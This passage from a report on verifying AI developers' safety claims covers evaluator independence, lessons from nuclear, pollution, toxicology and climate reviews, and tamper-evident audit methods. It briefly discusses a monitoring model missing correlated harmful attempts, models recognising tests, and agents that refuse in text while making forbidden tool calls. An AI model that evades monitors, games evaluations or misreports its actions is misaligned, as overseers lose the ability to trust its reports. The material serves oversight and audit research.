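| Adverse findings about a named model or developer, and a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Adverse findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate public response | 154 |

The last row is 86.0% of the 179. A response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 findings drew such a response. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

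The 86% of warnings counted as having no response include any that a company fixed quietly or addressed with a new safeguard it announced without crediting the report, so companies may have ignored fewer than that. If they had silently fixed half of these 154 warnings, the true response rate would be 102 out of 179, or 57%. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The study can't show which of these explanations applies, and it concludes only that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

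Silent fixes still make safety claims hard to verify. A reader who learns that a tester broke a safeguard in May can't know whether it works in September unless the company describes the repair or the tester tries again. Casper and his colleagues compare this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for companies to respond, fix problems and have someone verify the fixes.

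Casper also signed the Forum's letter, so he had already publicly supported stronger outside evaluation. Classifying the 1,120 findings required many judgements about what counts as significant or proportionate. Another team could test those judgements by coding a sample of the findings without seeing his team's answers.

### Who pays

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to models and free use of them, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. It is funded by donations, and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR also refuses money from employees of laboratories whose models it evaluates. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, and organisations linked to effective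 altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Several METR staff members used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Such ties could make a reviewer too gentle with former colleagues, and donors who worry about AI risk could reward alarming findings. Both possibilities are reasons to have reviewers with different backgrounds examine the same evidence, though neither proves that a particular conclusion is wrong.

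METR's free use of models is probably a smaller conflict of interest than it appears. With $71 million, METR could buy a good deal of access to public models. It can't buy access to unreleased models or a company's internal records, so for those it depends on the company's permission.

Other evaluators take fees from the developers they assess. The Forum's conditions allow this if payment doesn't depend on the findings, but a fixed fee can still put pressure on an evaluator that hopes for another contract. An evaluator whose income comes equally from four developers would lose a quarter of it if one ended its contract over a report it disliked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model for this".

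A pooled fund would weaken that pressure. All developers would pay into it under a fixed rule, perhaps in proportion to revenue or computing power, and an independent board would choose the evaluators and pay them. A developer that disliked a report would owe the same amount the next year and couldn't move the money to a gentler evaluator. The board would hold most of the power, so developers couldn't be allowed to appoint its members.

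Financial auditing has had the same conflict for decades, because companies pay for audits of their own accounts. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had recently been earning more from it for other services than for the audit. In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. It also created a board to inspect auditors' work, funded by pooled fees from public companies, but each company still pays its own auditor.

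The best experimental evidence for going further comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then cut their emissions.

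The trial combined pooled payment with random assignment and repeat measurements, so its results don't show how much the payment achieved alone. An AI fund that copied only the payment might get a much smaller benefit. Pollution auditors could also take readings at the chimney, whereas AI evaluators need the developer to grant access to its systems. METR already works without developers' money, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what it can see, which is why some people favour mandatory audits.

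## How other fields re-derived and documented risk figures

Nuclear engineers, epidemiologists, toxicologists and climate scientists have all published risk figures that outsiders later examined in detail. In each field, the outsiders found gaps in the records behind the figures, problems with how people used the figures, or both. New rules on documentation or review followed in three of the four fields.

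### A reactor study that experts struggled to follow

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. Earlier attempts had gone badly. General Electric tried in 1953 and gave up within a year, partly because its statisticians didn't know reactors and its engineers didn't know statistics (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). One of the commission's advisers doubted whether anyone yet knew how to make such an estimate (American Nuclear Society, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

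Rasmussen's team of more than 50 people finished the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, in October 1975. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over reactor safety, announced that someone living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

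Operating experience couldn't confirm these numbers. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That rules out a rate above roughly 1 in 100 per reactor-year, with 95% confidence, but is too little data to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 20,000. The team therefore had to calculate the rate from smaller failures that happen often enough to count.

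One of their tools was the event tree, which starts with a single mishap and follows what happens when each safety system works or fails. In a hypothetical example, a plant loses outside electricity once every five years. Its emergency generators fail to start 1 time in 100, and a separate steam-driven pump fails 1 time in 50.

| Generators | Pump | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
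| Work | Works | 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.98 | 0.19404 |
| Work | Fails | 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.02 | 0.00396 |
| Fail | Works | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.00196 |
| Fail | Fails | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.00004 |

If the core melts only when both systems fail, the plant should have one melt in 25,000 years. A reader who sees only that result can't tell that the 0.2 came from the local grid's records, the 0.01 from 300 test starts and the 0.02 from an engineer's guess. A fivefold error in the guess would cause a fivefold error in the result.

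The multiplication also assumes that the two systems fail independently. If they share a basement, a single flood could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The pump might then fail 1 time in 5 when the generators have already failed. That would make the rate 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one melt in 2,500 years, which is ten times the earlier rate even though neither system is less reliable on its own.

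In 1977, after a congressman expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed seven experts to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included past critics and defenders of the study. They weren't entirely independent, since one member, Robert Budnitz, joined the NRC's research office a month before the group reported.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the general method of Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study but called the study "inscrutable". It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and a reader who tried to reproduce a calculation had to trace it from the main report through one appendix after another. Rasmussen's team often didn't label whether a probability came from measurements, models or judgement.

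The calculation that drew the most criticism concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred takes all the rods with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these as the lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

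√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues thought the lower bound was absurdly low and saw no justification for the averaging method that gave 10⁻⁹. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," they wrote. Anyone could re-derive the 10⁻⁹ exactly, but doing so wouldn't show that it was a good estimate.

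In another case, recomputing was enough to expose the mistake. Critics had worried that a melted core would contaminate groundwater, and Rasmussen's team replied that radioactive strontium in a modest river would stay well below the legal limit for drinking water. Lewis and colleagues took the study's own inputs, a release of at least 100 curies a day into a river carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water per second. That river carries about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ litres a day, so the concentration is

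100 / (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ curies per litre

which was ten times the limit.

Finding a third error required knowledge of the machinery. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled its safety systems, and the last four pressure relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they had used up their shared supply of compressed air. To estimate how easily the valves might have failed sooner, Rasmussen's team assumed that they failed at random with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% chance of an earlier failure (1 − 1/e). Lewis and colleagues compared this to assuming that a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

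The team had also studied only two reactors in detail but applied the results to 98 others. Some of those lacked an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of one type of melt by a factor of ten. AI developers do something similar when they test one version of a model with its safeguards on and apply the result to another version.

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the overall risk estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was too small. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the study's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. The nuclear industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity companies' research institute, argued that the results were probably quite pessimistic and couldn't understate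 the risk by more than a factor of four.

The NRC accepted the Lewis review. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. The summary had compared immediate deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from other causes and left out later cancers, although reviewers of the draft had asked for clearer labels. The commission also told its staff to send the review to every known recipient of the study and never again to distribute one without the other. AI developers could adopt this rule with very little effort by linking every corrected system card or risk report to the criticism that prompted the correction.

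Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. At the study's estimated rate, the chance of a melt in 300 reactor-years was only 1.5%, and at five times that rate it was about 7%. The accident gave more reason to doubt the narrow range, though one accident can't show that the estimate was wrong.

The study had been much better at identifying which accidents to worry about. Rasmussen's team found that minor disturbances, small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and all three played a part at Three Mile Island. Six months before that accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these risks too little attention. The commission let staff use the study's methods to rank accidents or compare designs, but told them not to rely on its absolute probabilities without good data. This may be a sensible rule for AI too, since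 evidence that one safeguard blocks more attacks than another is easier to defend than a yearly probability of catastrophe.

The review made staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wary of probabilistic methods. The commission's *Reactor Safety Study* quotes Tom Murley, later a senior official there, as recalling that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". The methods regained support after the Three Mile Island accident. The commission had its next large study, a 1989 draft on five plants, peer reviewed before relying on the results. In 1995 it formally endorsed the use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation.

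### Two pollution studies with confidential records

In the 1990s, two American studies found that people in cities with more fine-particle pollution died sooner. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed about 8,000 adults, and the American Cancer Society study used data on several hundred thousand. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed strict limits on fine particles, based partly on these results, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and their files contained health histories and death records that could identify people.

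The two institutions asked the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded by both the EPA and vehicle makers, to arrange an independent check. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician in Ottawa, who received the confidential records and kept them private. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) covers both studies.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published results. It then tested whether other reasonable methods would give different answers. Separating the two steps helped because a dispute about the integrity of the data is different from a dispute about statistical models.

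For the audit, the team compared the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files. Checking a sample can be enough. If auditors find no errors in 250 randomly chosen records, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.2% of all the records are wrong. In this audit, the team found some mistakes, including programming errors that had cut short the recorded follow-up of some participants, but correcting them didn't change the conclusions.

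They then recomputed the relative risks. A relative risk of 1.26 means that the death rate in the more polluted place is 26% higher, after allowing for differences such as smoking. Both studies used a model in which a person's death rate at time *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx* + other factors)

where *h*₀ is the baseline rate and *x* is the pollution level. The relative risk between two places whose pollution differs by Δ*x* is then exp(*β*Δ*x*). In both studies, the headline figure compares the most polluted place with the least polluted. Pollution is in micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air.

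| Study | Difference in pollution | Original relative risk (95% interval) | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.18 |

The recomputed figures are very close to the originals. Readers can also use the table to check whether the two studies agree. Their headline figures are hard to compare directly because they cover different ranges of pollution, but both can be converted to a difference of 10 micrograms. The original results then become 1.26^(10/18.6), or 1.13, for Six Cities and 1.17^(10/24.5), or 1.07, for the other study. On this scale, the increase in risk is about twice as large in Six Cities, although the intervals overlap.

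Krewski's team also tested alternative models that added other pollutants, climate and social conditions, and varied how personal characteristics were treated. The link between particles and death largely persisted, but it was weaker among better-educated people. Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also associated with mortality, and including it weakened the association with particles. Part of the apparent effect of particles might therefore come from the wider mix of pollution.

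The re-analysis settled most of the argument about whether the data were sound, but not the argument about models. In its introduction, *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule 2012), a later follow-up of the Six Cities participants, noted continuing concerns that the relationship might not be linear and that few observations came from places with air as clean as current standards require. Two of the re-analysts, Krewski and Richard Burnett, later wrote a follow-up of the cancer society's data with Pope, one of its original investigators, and other colleagues. By then they were no longer outsiders to the study, though that doesn't undermine their earlier work.

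The same method would suit AI companies that can't publish transcripts of dangerous tests. A trusted team could compare a sample of transcripts with their grades, recompute the score, and then try other ways of counting crashes or eliciting the model. The Health Effects Institute had two advantages that most AI evaluators lack. Both the regulator and the regulated industry funded it, and the institutions that held the data had asked for the check.

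Demands to publish confidential data continued even after the data had been verified. In January 2021, the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to important studies if their underlying data weren't available for independent checking. A federal court threw the rule out a few weeks later. A similar rule for AI would need to count confidential review as access, or it would give less weight to the tests with the most dangerous transcripts.

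### Decomposed rats and laboratory records

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) did more than a third of all private toxicology testing in the United States. Companies sent its results to regulators to show that drugs, pesticides and other chemicals were safe. In 1976 a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined one of its rat studies and found serious problems. Investigators later discovered that staff had marked some animals "TBD", for "too badly decomposed" to examine, and had replaced dead animals without recording it.

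Later audits found that more than two-thirds of the Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) studies they examined were invalid, and a court convicted several people in 1983. According to ENSSER, a European network of scientists, the safety of 15% of American pesticides came into question. Regulators had for years accepted finished reports without comparing them with the laboratory's notebooks.

Laboratories other than IBT had problems too. According to the FDA, its inspections in the 1970s found that some laboratories hadn't followed acceptable practice and that their data weren't always good enough to show that a product was safe. The agency responded with the Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in June 1979 and cover how laboratories plan, conduct and record a study.

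| Part of the rules | What it requires | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | An approved written plan with the aims and methods, and a signed, dated reason for every change | Changing the method after seeing the results |
| Raw data | Original notes and worksheets from which someone could reconstruct the study, with corrections that leave the first entry readable | Rewriting inconvenient observations |
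| Quality-assurance unit | People independent of the study who inspect the work and compare the final report with the raw data | A report that doesn't match the notebooks |
| Archive | An orderly store of records and specimens, with a named person in charge and a minimum retention period | Losing the evidence before anyone asks for it |

The rules created a lot of work for laboratories. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) records that about 800 people came to three half-day sessions and asked some 300 questions. Peterson's *FDA GLP Regulations* lists five revisions between 1980 and 1991.

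The quality-assurance unit reports to the laboratory's own management, so without outside inspection it wouldn't meet even the lowest of the assurance levels for AI audits. The rules also generally exempt the unit's records of problems from FDA inspection. This encourages its staff to write frankly, but inspectors may not see the clearest warnings. An AI developer that set up a similar unit would face the same choice between candid internal reports and evidence that outsiders can use.

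Good records don't make a study well designed. A laboratory could follow every rule and still use too few animals, the wrong species or a dose too low to reveal the harm. If none of 20 rats develops a tumour, for example, the true rate could be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. ENSSER argues that Good Laboratory Practice doesn't guarantee scientific quality and objects that companies still pay the laboratories that test their products. An AI developer could likewise keep perfect records of a poorly chosen test.

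Fraud and weak enforcement also persisted under the rules. ENSSER points to Craven Laboratories, which committed another testing fraud in the 1990s, well after the rules took effect. The watchdog group POGO wrote to the FDA's centre for medical devices to complain about the centre's apparent decision not to enforce them. The rules make fabrication harder because a dishonest laboratory has to forge notebooks, specimens and inspection records that agree with one another, but someone still has to check that evidence.

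### How 2350 became 2035

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a report with a startling claim about the Himalayas. If the Earth kept warming at its current rate, the likelihood that the region's glaciers would disappear by 2035 was "very high". The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. Researchers later followed the claim back through magazines and reports:

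| Source | Claim | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Kotlyakov, a Russian glaciologist, in a 1996 UNESCO report | Glaciers outside the polar regions will shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350 | A rough projection for the world, not the Himalayas |
| *Down to Earth*, an Indian magazine, 1999 | Himalayan glaciers are very likely to disappear by 2035 | A different date and a different region |
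| *New Scientist*, 1999 | Glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas could disappear by 2035 | Remarks by a scientist, with no published study behind the date |
| WWF, 2005 | The same date, citing *New Scientist* | No check of the original research |
| IPCC, 2007 | Disappearance by 2035, with "very high" likelihood | One citation, to WWF |

The IPCC's wording closely matches the article in *Down to Earth*, which the chapter didn't cite. A reader who followed the chapter's only reference would have reached *New Scientist* instead and might never have found the 2350 projection. The 2035 date probably came from someone swapping two digits, though nobody has fully established who swapped them.

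A reader could see that something was wrong without being a glaciologist. The report's next sentence predicted that the glaciers would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035, the year they were supposed to have vanished. It also gave their present area as 500,000 square kilometres, although the same section put the Himalayan glaciers at about three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres.

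A nearby table also had an arithmetic error. It listed a retreat of 2,840 metres for the Pindari glacier between 1845 and 1966, an average of 135.2 metres a year. Those dates are 121 years apart, so the average should be 23.5 metres. Dividing by 21 gives 135.2, which suggests that somebody dropped a digit. Anyone who redid the division could have found this error, but not the mistaken date of 2035, which didn't come from any calculation in the chapter.

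The IPCC admitted the glacier error in January 2010. The InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, then reviewed the panel's procedures at the request of the IPCC and the United Nations. Its report that August found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage in the draft, but the authors hadn't properly addressed their comments and the review editors hadn't made them do so. The report also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements that had little evidence.

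The council recommended that authors give a traceable account of how they reached each rating of confidence or likelihood. The IPCC put this into its guidance for the next assessment. Authors now describe the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree, then explain how these led to the rating. Likelihood terms have fixed probability ranges, so "unlikely" means 0–33% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%.

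A traceable account for the glacier passage would have shown that "very high" rested on one report from a campaigning organisation. Writing one would probably have led the IPCC to remove the claim or look for its source. But guidance for IPCC authors had recommended traceable accounts in 2000, and many authors hadn't followed it. The later reform depended as much on editors enforcing the guidance as on its wording.

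Traceable accounts would suit AI risk reports that express likelihood in words, as Anthropic's August report does. Whenever it calls something "very unlikely", Anthropic could list the tests that support the judgment, the evidence against it, any disagreement among its staff and the probability it had in mind. Readers could then dispute specific steps in the reasoning, though documenting weak evidence carefully wouldn't make it stronger.

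### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Slow checks were still useful in these fields because the things they assessed lasted. The Lewis review appeared almost three years after the reactor study, and the pollution re-analysis came seven years after the first Six Cities results, but the reactors were still running and people were still breathing the same kinds of particles. AI companies replace their models within months, so a review as slow as the one Lewis led would describe a model that few people still used. METR was faster, reviewing Anthropic's February claims about automated research in May, but Anthropic had published its next risk report by August.

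Outside reviewers need access and an agreed method before a developer releases a model. Developers also need to keep their old tests, so each review can build on the last.

Published AI test questions can leak into training data, whereas a toxicology laboratory can publish its full protocol without affecting later experiments. The pollution re-analysis is therefore a better guide for AI evaluations than an open archive, because a few people saw everything and the public saw the results. However, Krewski's team could use death certificates, which record deaths whether or not anyone is running a study. AI evaluators often have to create the situation they want to observe, and the model may recognise it as a test.

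Scarce failure data is the biggest obstacle to copying the nuclear approach. Rasmussen's team could count failed pumps and valves but still had to guess at many of its inputs. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems causing catastrophes, and counts of smaller incidents go out of date as models improve and attackers learn from their failed attempts.

Common-cause failures may also be harder to rule out. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a second model that monitors it misses 1 attempt in 100. If the two events are independent, an undetected attempt occurs once in 100,000 tasks. But developers often train both models on similar data, so the monitor may be worst at noticing the kinds of attempt the first model makes. If it misses half of them, the rate is 1 in 2,000, or 50 times higher. An evaluator can't find this by testing the monitor on attempts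 from other sources, just as testing a pump on a dry day wouldn't show whether it works in a flooded basement.

AI developers have one large advantage over all four fields because they can log a software run in full and keep an exact copy of the model. Nobody could restage the Browns Ferry fire, and the rats at IBT had decomposed before anyone could examine them. If a developer saves the model, the harness and the transcript, a checker can read what happened and run the same test again.

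## Audit trails for AI evaluations

An audit trail is a set of records, made at the time and protected from undetected changes, from which someone else can reconstruct the work. AI developers need little storage to keep one. A transcript of two million tokens takes up about 8 megabytes, so a memory stick would hold all 50 runs of the invented network test. Deciding in advance what to keep is harder, because nobody can recover a setting that the harness didn't record.

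### One record, entry by entry

Take run 31 of the network test, one of the eight that crashed. A complete record might look like this:

| Entry | What the record holds for run 31 |
|---|---|
| Model | A fingerprint of the saved model file; refusals relaxed, other safeguards off |
| Harness | Version 4.2 of the code, a copy of the simulated network, a limit of three hours |
| Prompt | The full instructions and the description of every tool |
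| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 200,000 tokens, random seed 31 |
| Events | Every output, command and reply, each with its time |
| Status | Crashed after 45 minutes, with the error message "server out of memory" |
| Grade | No success, from version 7 of the grading script |
| Exclusion | Kept and counted as a failure, under rule 3 of the protocol |
| Analysis | The script that turned the 50 grades into 36% |
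| Approvals | Protocol signed on 2 March, result signed on 9 March, one written objection |

The model entry uses a fingerprint because a company can change a model without changing its name. Saving the temperature and the seed doesn't guarantee that a second run will match the first. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences sometimes change a word, after which the two runs diverge. The list of events may therefore be the only way to find out what happened, which makes it the most valuable entry.

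If another model graded the run, the record also needs that model's version, instructions and full replies. Otherwise, someone who regrades the run a year later may use a different grading model without knowing it.

The error message and the events together support the exclusion entry, because they show whether the model itself caused the crash. The date of the exclusion rule also matters, because if it is 2 March, the developer wrote the rule before it had any results, but if it is 10 March, the developer could have chosen the rule to keep the score below 40%.

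A developer that claims it ran an evaluation only 50 times needs a numbered list of every run it launched, in addition to the records of individual runs, because those records can't show whether there were others. Toxicology laboratories have had to keep similar records since the Good Laboratory Practice rules took effect.

### What evaluation software leaves out

Common evaluation tools fall well short of this. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined what 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents do when a rollout (one attempt by an agent at a task) fails for technical reasons, or when a grader crashes or returns something unreadable.

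None of the 50 repositories reports the number of failed, errored or skipped rollouts next to the headline score. Masters and colleagues counted one repository twice because two of its tests work differently, which gives 51 entries. In 31 of these, the software drops such rollouts without showing how many. In 11 it includes them in the score, and in 9 it logs them elsewhere. For the network test, which had eight crashes, software would print 43% if it dropped them and 36% if it counted them as failures, without showing the number of crashes in either case.

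The audit also found 37 cases in which two codebases report different success rates, costs or times for what should be the same evidence. The largest difference in success rates was 24.6 percentage points, between the best and worst prompt templates for one family of models on a multiple-choice test. That example doesn't really belong with the others, because a different prompt can produce different answers. The two codebases were running slightly different tests, and saved transcripts couldn't show how the model would have answered the other prompt.

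Masters and colleagues avoid this problem in their regrading experiments by reusing outputs that other researchers had already published and changing only the scoring rule.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA (science questions) | Software for running the tests or extracting answers | 0.6 and 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp (web searches) | Matching by rule, or a model as judge | 4.2 points |
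| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | Missing fixes counted as failures, or left out | Gap between two agents falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench (tasks that require tools) | Checking the final database, or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Pass mark set at above the median, or at a gold medal | 34.2% falls to 13.3% |

Missing fixes on SWE-bench affect scores in the same way as the crashed runs. Both agents used the same version of GPT-4o, but one submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 problems and the other for only 4. Scores of 116 and 194 solved problems, respectively, would fit the published gaps. These are 23.2% and 38.8% of all 500 problems, but 25.8% and 39.1% of the problems for which each agent submitted a fix. Leaving out missing fixes raises the score more for the agent that submitted fewer fixes, which narrows the difference between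 the agents from 15.6 to 13.3 percentage points.

MLE-Bench shows the largest change, but this is the least surprising result because a harder pass mark lowers the pass rate. The τ-bench result is more worrying because changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent that reaches the right result after an unnecessary step could pass a check of the final database but fail a check of its tool calls. Both graders are defensible, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one was used.

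These effects may not be typical. Masters and colleagues could use only benchmarks with published outputs and at least two public scoring rules, and these may be the ones people already disagreed about. Still, it makes sense that changing the scoring rule hardly affects tests with one short answer and matters more when a grader has to judge a long series of actions.

Auditors can also use stored rollouts to study behavior that the score doesn't measure. One released dataset labels both what agents wrote and which tools they used. Of 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 (20.6%) included a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent visibly refused the harmful request while carrying out part of it. Masters and colleagues present this as a new analysis, although the original paper's subtitle, "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety in LLM agents", suggests that the original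 researchers had noticed the problem too.

Masters and colleagues propose a format called a rollout card, which contains the full record of each run and a list of the rules used to produce each score. It also has a "drops manifest", which lists the runs and fields left out of each score, along with anything the publisher removed and why. Evaluation Cards, by comparison, record a result's settings but not the run itself.

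Masters and colleagues have released 21 examples, all made from completed experiments. They acknowledge that a card can't stop a developer from choosing a flattering measure, redacting material or reporting selectively. They found their four examples of reuse through a wider search, in which most public releases had kept only final outputs.

### Making a log hard to change

A developer could also edit a rollout card after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash function can make such edits visible. It turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

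The next step is to chain the entries. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. In a toy version, success is 1, failure is 2 and crash is 3. The chain starts at 5, and each step puts the new digit after the previous value, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The right-hand columns show the result if someone later changes run 2 from a success to a failure.

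| Run | True result | Chain value | Altered result | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 52 | Failure | 52 |
| 2 | Success | 36 | Failure | 37 |
| 3 | Crash | 72 | Crash | 82 |
| 4 | Failure | 43 | Failure | 46 |

One change alters every later value in the chain. With only 97 possible values, a cheat could find other edits that bring the chain back to 43. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for a cheat to find such edits in practice.

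The developer could still change run 2 and recompute the whole chain. The protection works only if someone outside the developer already has the original value, 43, so the developer has to publish the latest value regularly or send it to a regulator. From then on, if the developer changes an earlier entry, the recomputed value won't match the one it shared.

Even a published chain can omit runs. A developer could make 80 runs, log only the 50 least alarming ones, and still have a valid chain. Hiding runs would be harder if the software wrote a numbered entry at the start of each one, before anyone knew the result, and an auditor compared the number of entries with the computing bills.

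A hash can also prove that a developer chose its rules in advance. Before the test, it publishes a commitment:

*c* = H(protocol ‖ random number)

A developer can commit to an evaluation protocol before running it by publishing *c*, a hash of the protocol and a random number. Afterwards the developer reveals both, and anyone can recompute *c*. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a few likely protocols, hash each one and see which matched. A developer could still publish two commitments, one to counting crashes as failures and another to leaving them out, then reveal whichever gave the better score. A public register should therefore show all of a developer's commitments, including any it never reveals.

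Hashes can also help when transcripts are confidential. The developer builds a Merkle tree by hashing each transcript, combining the hashes in pairs, and then combining the results in pairs until one value remains, which it publishes. Later, the developer can show an auditor a single transcript and prove that it belongs to the set by supplying a few other hashes, about six for a set of 50. The auditor can therefore check ten transcripts chosen at random without seeing the rest.

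### Running the test in sealed hardware

A chained log can't prove that the named model really produced the text in it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into or interfere with. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software it is running. The method works like this:

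1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up and attests to its own software, and the developer and auditor check this.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material.
4. The environment runs the test and releases a single score, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and questions.
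5. The attestation goes into a public log. A customer who later uses the model in a similar environment can check that it is the one that got the score.

The last step addresses whether the tested model is the one people use, which most system cards leave open. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

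| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, not sealed | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip, not sealed | $0.12 | 202 |

By Schnabl and colleagues' figures, the sealed environment costs about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. It costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary, unsealed processor, which in turn costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip ($2.61 against $0.12). Their abstract-level summary is easy to misread because it lists the two ratios together, as if both described the sealed environment.

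Speed is the bigger obstacle. If each of the 50 runs in the network test used a million tokens, the prototype would take about 315 days and cost about $2,900, compared with three days and $60 on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect sealed graphics chips to reduce the overhead to a factor of perhaps five, but the technology they considered couldn't split a model across several chips, which the largest models require.

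Compressing the model also changed its score. The compressed, sealed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on the graphics chip got 58.9%. If MMLU were a test of dangerous knowledge with a threshold of 55%, the developer could publish a genuine certificate for the compressed version, which scored below the threshold, even though the full model scored above it.

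Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such environments. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from different makers and choose which result to believe, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

### Proving a score with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a hardware maker. They let a checker verify the result of a calculation without seeing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, with the model's parameters as the secret input.

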